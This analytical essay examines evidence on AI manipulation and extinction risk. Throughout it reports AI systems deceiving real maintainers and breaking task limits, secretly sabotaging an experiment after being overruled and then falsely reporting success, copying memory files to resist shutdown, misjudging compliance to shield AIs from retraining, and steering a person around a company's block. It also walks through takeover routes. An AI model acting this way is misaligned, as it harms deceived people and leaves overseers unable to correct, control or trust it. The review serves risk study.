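The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and nobody monitored the runs live. Mistakes in some prompts also made the task look impossible within its intended limits. But nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and in some runs an agent broke the limits even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

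AISI reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is hard to interpret because the nine runs were not independent. Agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. One agent's sustained effort also accounted for most of the 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

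AISI also doesn't know when the agent recognised that its actions were real, or how far it believed they were part of a fictional test. If it took the maintainers for characters in an exercise, it wasn't trying to deceive real people. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that people should take the incident extremely seriously. He argued that agents from several developers keep choosing methods their operators never authorised, even though the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it.

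Mitchell's point is a good reason to doubt that the agent had turned against its operators. But the people it tried to deceive would have been no safer if it had only been taking its task too far.

An agent might not stop even if it suspected that the people were real. Anthropic's analysis of biased reasoning came from four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In one, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. However, these were attacks on computers, so they do not show how the model would treat a person it knew to be real.

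In an earlier case, outside any test, an AI agent that contributed to open-source software published a personal attack in February 2026 on a maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer investigated and, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its anonymous operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down", but the operator denied telling it to attack anyone. This was closer to bullying than to manipulation, since the maintainer could see what the agent was doing.

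### Threats and deception in simulated tests

Simulations let researchers study more extreme behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional situations where something blocked their goals. Models from every developer sometimes chose harmful actions such as blackmail or corporate espionage, according to a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

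The company's models have since behaved much better in the original blackmail tests, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems. In one scenario, the model under test worked on a research project that would remove another AI's ability to report on its own inner states. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected. After its managers overruled it, it secretly altered the experiment to have no effect and reported that everything had gone well. It did something like this in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other eleven models, only one intervened secretly, and only once, though many interfered openly.

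In another scenario, an AI's behavior came closer to manipulating a person. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at an AI company and found signs that the company was about to publish a misleading safety claim. Managers told Claude to drop the matter, and its attempts to contact outsiders failed. It then turned to Jenny, a nervous junior researcher played by another AI. It gave her evidence she would not have found alone, warned her that the files might soon disappear, and told her that a question from her would "fit naturally" into a discussion among outside researchers. It helped her write the question, and she posted it.

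The assistant also warned Jenny about the risk to her job and told her she did not have to act. Lynch and colleagues thought its private reasoning showed moral conflict more than calculated manipulation. Most of this was persuasion, because Jenny knew what the assistant was trying to get her to do, and the cause was good. Still, the assistant achieved its goal through a human after the company had blocked every direct route, which is how people who make the takeover argument expect a confined AI to behave. Lynch and colleagues could not measure how often this happens, because they had no reliable automatic way to detect it when each message seems reasonable on its own.

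### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

A scenario in which managers ignore every warning and the evidence is about to vanish resembles a thriller plot, and a model trained on human writing may simply continue the story. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they adjusted their scenarios until they found failures. The result of 11 runs out of 20 is therefore not an estimate of how often Gemini would sabotage real work.

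Researchers at AISI itself had made a more general criticism a year before the incident. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers risked doing the same. The story of Jenny is a vivid anecdote, and it is easy to read a human motive into it.

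But an artificial scenario can also make a model look safer than it is. In tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, researchers found internal signs that it suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers suppressed this kind of suspicion inside another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent. (Altering a model's internal workings may have had other effects too.)

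In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in more than 1,000 scenarios covering deception, influence operations and several other kinds of strategic misbehaviour. The models showed risky behaviour in 14 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer generations did much better, but the researchers suspect that some of them may have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

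Gemini's results do not show whether suspecting a test makes sabotage more or less likely. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. AISI's incident partly answers the objection, because the maintainers were real and nobody had written a scenario to tempt the agent into deceiving them.

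### What the evidence supports

People who discuss these cases often treat three separate claims as one: that AI can manipulate people, that it sometimes does so to complete a task it was given, and that it has lasting goals of its own that manipulation would serve.

The evidence that AI can manipulate people is strong. It includes the persuasion experiments and AISI's studies, in which Gausen reports that AI systems beat humans at deception. However, manipulation that works on volunteers in conversation will not work on everyone, and software maintainers had good reasons to check a stranger's code.

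There is also good evidence that AI sometimes deceives people to complete an assigned task, since an agent did so in AISI's test without anyone suggesting it. The simulations make it less likely that this was an isolated case. How often it happens in ordinary use is unknown. The Record reports that AISI has begun to search about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour, which should help answer that question, although tests with the filters off also differ from ordinary use.

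The evidence that AI systems have lasting goals of their own is much weaker. AISI thinks the agent acted as it did to solve the challenge. Anthropic found no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task" in its own four incidents. Unlike Anthropic's models, the agent in AISI's test tried to hide what it had done, but it could have done this to complete the task rather than to pursue a goal of its own.

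The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, although it did not involve manipulation. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74 per cent of the time when told in the prompt that the correct answer would help train such refusals out of future models, but only 3 per cent of the time when told that the wrong answer would do so.

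Nobody had asked the model to protect future AI systems from retraining, so it was acting on a preference that went beyond its task. In another simulation, Gemini had instructions to accept being shut down, but it secretly copied its memory files and wrote that it would be "proactive about my own continuity". These results suggest that models can act on preferences their tasks didn't give them, but they don't show a model pursuing one plan across tasks, as an AI seeking lasting control would have to do.

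However, an assigned task that never ended could have some of the same effects as a lasting goal. An agent told to keep a company's systems running always has a reason to mislead whoever wants to turn it off, whereas one told to solve a puzzle has no reason to deceive anyone once it has the answer. The agent that targeted the software project kept up its deception for about a day and a half.

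## What it would take to get from manipulated people to extinction

Even if an AI deceived everyone it needed to, the deception alone would not kill anyone. A false belief kills only through what people do or fail to do because of it, and the deaths have a physical cause, such as a bomb, a disease or a failed harvest. People have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, but such deaths happen one at a time and could not add up to eight billion.

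To cause extinction, a manipulator would have to get people to set off something far more destructive, keep others from stopping it, and then reach and kill the survivors, which is the hardest part.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention keeps a disaster from starting, response keeps it from becoming a global catastrophe, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They write the probability that a given risk gets through all three as:

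p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it ends in extinction if it becomes global.

Manipulation could greatly weaken prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that people tend to avoid and discourage whatever harms them, so a very harmful process must either need little human help or get around this avoidance. Deception is one way to get around it. An engineer who would never knowingly disable a safety system might do so if she believed she was testing it. The deceiver may not need to fool many people, because some systems, such as nuclear command, give a few people a lot of power.

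People's ability to respond to a danger is vulnerable too. They find it harder to cooperate when they trust each other less, and they react late to a danger they don't recognise. Lies about the danger make both problems worse.

Manipulation has much less effect on resilience. Some people live in isolated communities or serve on submarines, and others have several years' worth of stored food. An AI would struggle to manipulate islanders who have no internet connection. To kill all these people, a catastrophe would have to reach everywhere, like a poison spread through the whole atmosphere, travel with people, like a virus, or involve someone hunting down survivors. It could also cause extinction without killing them directly, by ruining their environment or their ability to recover.

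To take invented numbers, if c and g are each 10 per cent and e is 0.1 per cent, the risk of a global catastrophe is 1 in 100 and the risk of extinction is 1 in 100,000. If manipulation doubles both c and g, the risk of catastrophe rises to 1 in 25 and the risk of extinction to 1 in 25,000. Most people would find the increase in the risk of catastrophe more urgent.

Resilience can weaken, though, especially if one disaster closely follows another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, and the congestion kept the planes from using separate routes to taxi and take off. Even so, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, considers total extinction "a very high bar" for several threats combined.

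### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2025, is the most direct attempt to find out whether an AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the method in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and together they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

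They examined three routes. The table combines Vermeer's account with study passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered disease | Extinction cannot be ruled out | Communities that cut themselves off |
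| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat | Making enough gas without anyone stopping it |

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team believed a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality. But an AI would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves, and by then the infrastructure it ran on would almost certainly have shut down.

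The heating route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. But the team could not see what AI would add to such a plan.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, concludes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it while avoiding detection, and the ability to survive without human maintainers.

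Deception is therefore necessary in RAND's account, but far from sufficient. The AI would also have to survive without people, yet it has the most reason to manipulate them while they still run its power stations, when killing them all would also destroy the AI. Robots could end that dependence quickly. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". If manipulation contributed to extinction this way, it would probably do so years before anyone died, by helping an AI get control of the robots.

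Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that RAND made the task look too hard. It argues that once an AI has control, killing a population is easy even with simple technology, as many genocides have shown, and that the AI could have billions of years to finish. The long timescale is a good answer to the point about isolated survivors, who might hide from an AI for a few months but probably not for centuries. But the argument assumes that the AI has already taken control and can keep it, which is the most disputed part.

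### Who would intend the killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents a set of stories for people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. It sorts them by who, if anyone, intends to kill. The last column of the table shows where each story involves influence over people.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | What kills people | Role of influence |
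|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics | Mostly hunger, as solar panels replace farms | Robots argue for their own rights and befriend people |
| States | Automated drone forces retaliate against each other | Global war | None needed |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease | The disease | Little needed |
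| Individuals | Extremists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds | The attack and the conflicts that follow | Online communities make mass murder seem normal |
| An AI | A social media AI obtains a more capable AI and the two seize power | War, then the destruction of all organic life | An employee is bribed and frightened, and many people side with the AIs |

The five classes cover every possible case, because any mass killing either has an intention behind it or doesn't. But the stories only illustrate the classes, and Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely each story is. They also define "omnicide" as the killing of all or *almost* all humans, so a story can count even if some people survive. The robotics company's disease, for example, kills "most humans". The stories therefore only partly meet Marcus's demand for an account of how every human being dies.

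Manipulation also plays a smaller part in the stories than one might expect. Even when the AI seizes power, the decisive human act comes from an employee who takes a bag of cash from a slightly menacing robot. Linch's definition of persuasion excludes simple bribes and crude threats, so it would not cover this case.

RAND found extinction implausible by any of its three routes unless somebody deliberately sought it. Critch and Tsimerman disagree that anyone has to want extinction, and in their story about robots and farmland, nobody does. Both could be right, because RAND examined attacks on people who can still fight back, whereas the people in the story have already lost their economic and political power.

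### Deceived leaders in a nuclear crisis

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the alert up the chain of command. He decided it was false and reported a malfunction instead. As the Irregular Warfare Center recounts, the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as a missile.

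Nobody was trying to deceive Petrov, but a deceiver could have tried to overcome his doubts by faking a second source that agreed with the first, much as the fraudsters who robbed Arup faked the colleagues an employee trusted. RAND calls forged data or signals "hard" disinformation, and messages that gradually convince leaders a strike is necessary "soft" disinformation. The soft kind need not be false. Stanford FSI's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, a summary of work by the security analyst Herb Lin, also lists true but misleading information and distractions among the things that could raise nuclear risk.

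AI could make leaders easier to deceive by giving them less time to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats this as the most important way AI affects stability between nuclear powers, because hurried officials check less and consult fewer people. Stress also makes leaders more likely to trust a machine over their own judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. A deceiver could also target staff. NTI's 2025 study of nuclear security warns of AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for that security, though it also predicts that AI will make warnings of attack more reliable.

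States already use deception in nuclear crises. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) describes research by Polina Sinovets on Russia's claim in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb". Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and so protect 20,000 to 30,000 retreating Russian troops. No strike followed. AI models can themselves deceive an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis and signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Such deception is fairly normal in a war game, though it would be alarming if the model were advising a government.

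The early steps on this route are believable, but the last one, from war to extinction, is the weakest. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Other researchers expect less smoke and fewer deaths, and even the higher estimate could leave roughly 3 billion people alive. The more likely outcome is a global catastrophe worse than any in history, which would become existential only if civilisation never recovered.

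### Recruits for mass killing

Some people want to kill on an enormous scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and attacked people with nerve agents. It hoped to kill everyone except its several thousand members. Even if it had succeeded, humanity would not have gone extinct, because there would have been about as many survivors as Vermeer thinks the species needs to recover.

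Critch and Tsimerman suggest that others might want nobody to survive because they see extinction as a punishment for humanity's crimes, an end to suffering, a fresh start for AI, or the ultimate display of power. Such people must be very rare, but a chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of users could look for them, encourage them and introduce them to one another.

Recruiting people is risky, however, because any of them may talk. If each recruit has a one-in-ten chance of giving the plot away, a group of five has a 59 per cent chance of keeping it secret, and a group of 20 only 12 per cent. This is one reason to expect the most dangerous plots to involve less persuasion as AI improves. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* observes that large projects have always needed many workers, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join. If AI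 can do the work, a single person who already wants mass death may need no recruits. AI Impacts adds that the argument does not show how large this effect would be, and that AI should also speed up work on defences.

The hardest step is therefore building a weapon that also reaches people who are hiding from it, not finding people willing to use it. Most such plots would probably fail or kill people in only one place. A successful one could cause a global catastrophe, but extinction would be likely only if the attackers, or an AI working for them, could keep pursuing survivors after society had collapsed.

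### People who help an AI take control

People could help an AI seize power without wanting anyone dead. Some might think it would govern better than politicians do, and others might want to be on the winning side. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, more than a few per cent of humanity but less than half accept the AIs as their government. With the AIs' help, these people win the war that follows.

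This route best explains how there could be no survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that, unlike a virus, an adversary who wants to kill everyone can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. An AI in lasting control might also kill everyone unintentionally. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the fear that such a system could remake the environment for its own purposes without regard for whether people survived.

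But for extinction to follow, the AI must have a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival. It must also take control, keep it and learn to manage without human workers. The first requirement is the least supported for now, because there is only weak evidence that current systems have lasting goals of their own. If an AI did take over, people might well remain alive but powerless, at least for a long time. That would be an existential catastrophe, and extinction could follow from it more easily than from any other outcome considered here.

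### Societies too divided to respond

Division can make another disaster deadlier, though it kills nobody by itself. Drollette links deepfakes to a general distrust of evidence and expertise that affects everything from healthcare to climate policy. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* reports on a study that found AI-enabled deception in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, including cases where it encouraged violence.

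Delay matters most when a danger grows exponentially. If infections double every four days and arguments over whether the outbreak is real hold up the response for 12 days, the authorities will face eight times as many cases. Delay matters less when most of the damage happens at once, as in a large asteroid impact.

However, a divided society is in danger of extinction only if something else can already kill everyone. This is the weakest step in this route to extinction, and the same weakness applies to accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms wear a society down. Distrust might even save a few people. Villagers who believe nothing the government says may refuse a vaccine, but they may also be the first to block the road into their valley to keep the disease out. So division is much more likely to help a national disaster spread worldwide than to make a global disaster kill everyone.

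### Companions in place of partners

Influence could end humanity without any weapon if people preferred AI companions to human partners and stopped having children, because everyone would eventually die of old age. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out falling births because they are concerned with killing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention births that stay below replacement level, but as a result of environmental change rather than technology that people enjoy.

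If the population shrank by a third every generation, and each generation lasted 30 years, it would take 36 generations, or about 1,080 years, to fall from 8 billion to below 4,000. If it halved every generation, it would still take about 630 years. People would have centuries to notice and respond.

The decline would also have to include everyone. If one person in a hundred avoided AI companions, that would be 80 million people, and their children might well avoid them too. As long as these families had enough children to replace themselves, the population would eventually stop falling. The need to include everyone is therefore the weakest part of the argument. The evidence for the first step is also thin. The trials of companion-like AI measured attachment and loneliness over a few weeks, which is weak evidence of whether people will have children ten years later. Researchers already expect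 the world's population to peak and start falling this century, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, and AI companions might speed that up. A smaller and older population is a far more likely result than extinction.

The main exception would be an AI that already controlled society and aimed to eliminate humanity. It could encourage childlessness for a thousand years without using violence.

### Multiplying the steps

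The route through an AI takeover could be divided into five steps: the AI has a dangerous lasting goal, it manipulates the people who could stop it, it gains lasting control, it learns to manage without humans, and everyone dies. If each step had a 50 per cent chance and none affected the others, the chance of extinction by this route would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3 per cent.

But the steps probably do affect one another. An AI that can fool its overseers is also more likely to be able to run a power station. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be extremely capable. If it does, each step has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if not, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance on average, but the chance that all five happen is now about 30 per cent.

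| Invented assumptions | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| One route, five independent steps at 50% | 3% |
| The same route, with every step depending on how capable AI is | 30% |
| Five separate routes, each with a 3% chance | 15% |
| One route with two more steps at 50% that the first estimate left out | 0.8% |
| One route with one more step at 1% that the first estimate left out | 0.03% |

The highest figure is about a thousand times the lowest, though every row starts from the same five 50% chances. Someone can therefore get a frightening number by adding routes or a reassuring one by dividing the route into more steps. Dividing it is legitimate only if each new step is necessary and its probability takes the earlier steps into account. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula does this, because g and e are the chances of getting through a layer given that the earlier ones have failed.

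People most often leave out the step in which the last survivors die. That step also limits how much any one route can add to the total risk of extinction. If a global catastrophe has only a 1 per cent chance of leaving no survivors, a single route can add at most 1 percentage point, however likely its earlier steps are. An AI takeover matters so much because it might raise the chance that no one survives.

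### Whether the routes need human weaknesses

Even if nobody could be manipulated, a nuclear war could still start, since Petrov's false alarm involved no deceiver and leaders can choose war with accurate information. A person who already wanted mass death could still use AI to pursue it. An AI might still take control by hacking or by force, and people who had lost their place in the economy might still starve.

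The other two routes would mostly disappear. People would still disagree, but nobody could divide them with false majorities or forged evidence. Some might still choose AI companions over partners, but they would do so knowingly, and no company could keep them by exploiting their loneliness.

So the routes that depend most on human weaknesses are unlikely to cause extinction, and manipulation is not needed to start the ones that could kill the most people. The partial exception is when people help an AI that seeks control. Such an AI might eventually have no use for people, but if it could not get money, machines and access by hacking, it would first have to persuade someone to provide them.

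## How strong the evidence is for near-term and for long-term catastrophe

People who forecast human extinction have to rely on arguments or on evidence about smaller events, because no one could observe extinction and report on it afterwards. AI has also not yet caused a global catastrophe. People who disagree about whether catastrophe will come soon or later may therefore disagree about how probable it is, how good the evidence is, or both.

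### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is observed harm, such as the $25 million that fraudsters took from Arup. Controlled experiments show cause and effect more clearly, but under artificial conditions. Forecasters can also extrapolate a trend, for instance by assuming that AI will keep improving at its recent rate. The last kind of evidence is argument from premises, such as the claim that an AI with a lasting goal would have a reason to deceive anyone who could switch it off. Such an argument may be sound, but one false premise can undermine it, and there may be no measurement that shows which premise is false.

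The table grades the evidence that AI could cause each outcome by exploiting human weaknesses.

| Outcome | Within five years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Strong: people have already lost money to AI fraud, and experiments show that AI changes beliefs and choices | Fairly strong: the causes will probably persist, but nobody has tested future models or future defences |
| Global catastrophe | Weak: some early steps have happened on a small scale, but manipulation by AI has never caused worldwide damage | Weak to moderate: damage has longer to build up, but the evidence is mostly trends and argument |
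| Extinction | Very weak: it needs several untested steps in quick succession | Weak: more time removes some obstacles, but the case is almost entirely argument |

These grades describe how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, not how likely it is to happen. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb correctly predicted that it would explode, though they had never seen one do so. But they had tested many parts of their theory in the laboratory, whereas nobody has tested most of the steps between a manipulative AI and human extinction.

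The evidence for ordinary harm is stronger for the next five years than for later, because next year's frauds will probably resemble this year's. The evidence for extinction is slightly stronger for the long term. RAND's researchers concluded that an AI could not kill everyone unless it could survive without human maintainers, and machines that could replace those people are more plausible by 2050 than by 2030.

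### What the International AI Safety Report found

Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They found plenty of evidence on manipulation from experiments and much less from ordinary life. In one of the more alarming experiments they cite, 108 people worked on realistic tasks involving 40,000-word documents, with money at stake. Within half an hour, AI sabotage had raised their error rate by 40 percentage points.

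Outside the laboratory, one study estimated that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints written by people. But only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media counted as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues concluded that people use AI to manipulate others, but found little systematic evidence that this is widespread or works better than older methods. They thought the risk could rise sharply as people come to depend on AI, or level off because persuasion is hard in the real world.

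They also examined loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices. For this to happen, an AI would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a position that gave it the opportunity.

The evidence here came mostly from staged tests. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. One model copied what it had been led to believe were its own weights to a new server. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not combine such skills over long periods in the real world, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether today's abilities would grow into a real danger. The experts they surveyed ranged from those who find extinction plausible to those who think that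 AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch it in time.

Some of these judgements are already out of date. The review found that AI was at least as persuasive as non-experts, and AI has since beaten elite debaters. It also found that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long, but the agent in AISI's test kept deceiving real software maintainers for about a day and a half. The newer cases strengthen the evidence that AI has some of the skills it would need and sometimes uses them without instructions. They add little evidence about whether people could regain control, because a few suspicious strangers defeated the agent.

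### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy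 or privacy.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new precautions are taken. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0 per cent.

Every expert also chose the three risks that worried them most. Disinformation and influence operations came third, chosen by 22.1 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) and the concentration of power (23.5 per cent). Influence operations, however, were not among the five risks with the highest average severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a worry but 20th for severity. Loss of human agency, in which people hand over important decisions to AI, was not in the top five on either list. The experts put the chance of catastrophe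 from each of these three risks at between 5 and 10 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions.

Overreliance ranks low for severity even though it is among the better documented risks. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. They also cite an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest average severity, though they are much less well documented. These ratings could be consistent, since experts may rate a harm as less severe once researchers have seen its limits, and nobody knows how bad an unfamiliar harm could get. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical precedent, such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

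The percentages cannot be added together, because one disaster could fall under several of the 24 headings. The threshold for catastrophe is also far below extinction, since a million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and a loss of $100 billion might not even be a global catastrophe.

The experts may also have been unusually worried. All of them worked on the risks of AI, some had put themselves forward, and only a fifth of the invitees the researchers could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records do.

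### Estimates of extinction

Several groups have estimated the probability of extinction itself. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to do so.

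A year earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had brought together specialists in AI and other dangers with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They spent months debating the probability of disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100, but their estimates barely converged. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

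In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI could kill all humans. CBS News reported this in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), after a colleague of Hubinger's had resigned over similar concerns. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

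| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No limit | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers | The same, from inability to control AI | No limit | 10% (median) |
| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
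| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar | By 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |

Hubinger's estimate is at least 26 times the superforecasters', although it covers ten years and theirs covered 78. If each risk were spread evenly over its period, Hubinger's would be about 1 per cent a year and theirs about 0.005 per cent, a difference of roughly 200 times. (Neither would accept an even spread, since both presumably expect the danger to depend on how capable AI becomes.)

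### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the questions. Someone who expects people to survive under the permanent control of machines should answer the AI researchers' question with a high probability and the tournament's with a low one. Wording also matters when the outcome is the same. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the researchers' second answer should not have been higher than their first. It could have been higher because different people answered the two questions, but most likely naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

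The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, and Saeri and colleagues' experts answered a year before the latest estimates of how fast AI is improving. Some of the superforecasters might give a very different number today.

Even so, it is hard to decide whom to believe. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did, while the leaders of AI companies overestimated it only slightly. This is a good reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to prefer their forecasts of whether it would kill everyone, which also depends on war, disease, politics and how people behave in emergencies.

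Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when someone with Hubinger's job says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to very low estimates. An estimate of 0.38 per cent looks more precise than "more than 10 per cent", but nobody has been able to check either.

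None of these figures is for manipulation alone. The AI researchers and the tournament's forecasters considered every way AI might cause extinction, including war and engineered disease. Hubinger's main worry was superintelligence that emerges when AI repeatedly improves itself, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news report. Such a system might manipulate people, but it might not need to.

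Saeri and colleagues' study has the opposite problem, because it splits manipulation across many headings. It lists influence operations as one risk and targeted manipulation by fraudsters as another. It puts emotional dependence under overreliance, an AI's powers of persuasion under dangerous capabilities, and an AI that manipulates people for its own ends under misalignment. An expert who feared manipulation most could have chosen any of these headings.

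A survey could address the role of human weaknesses more directly by asking each person to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, and the chance if nobody could be manipulated into helping the AI or ignoring the danger. The difference between the two estimates would show how much of the risk people attribute to human weaknesses, though it would still be a matter of opinion.

### If the long term is only a year away

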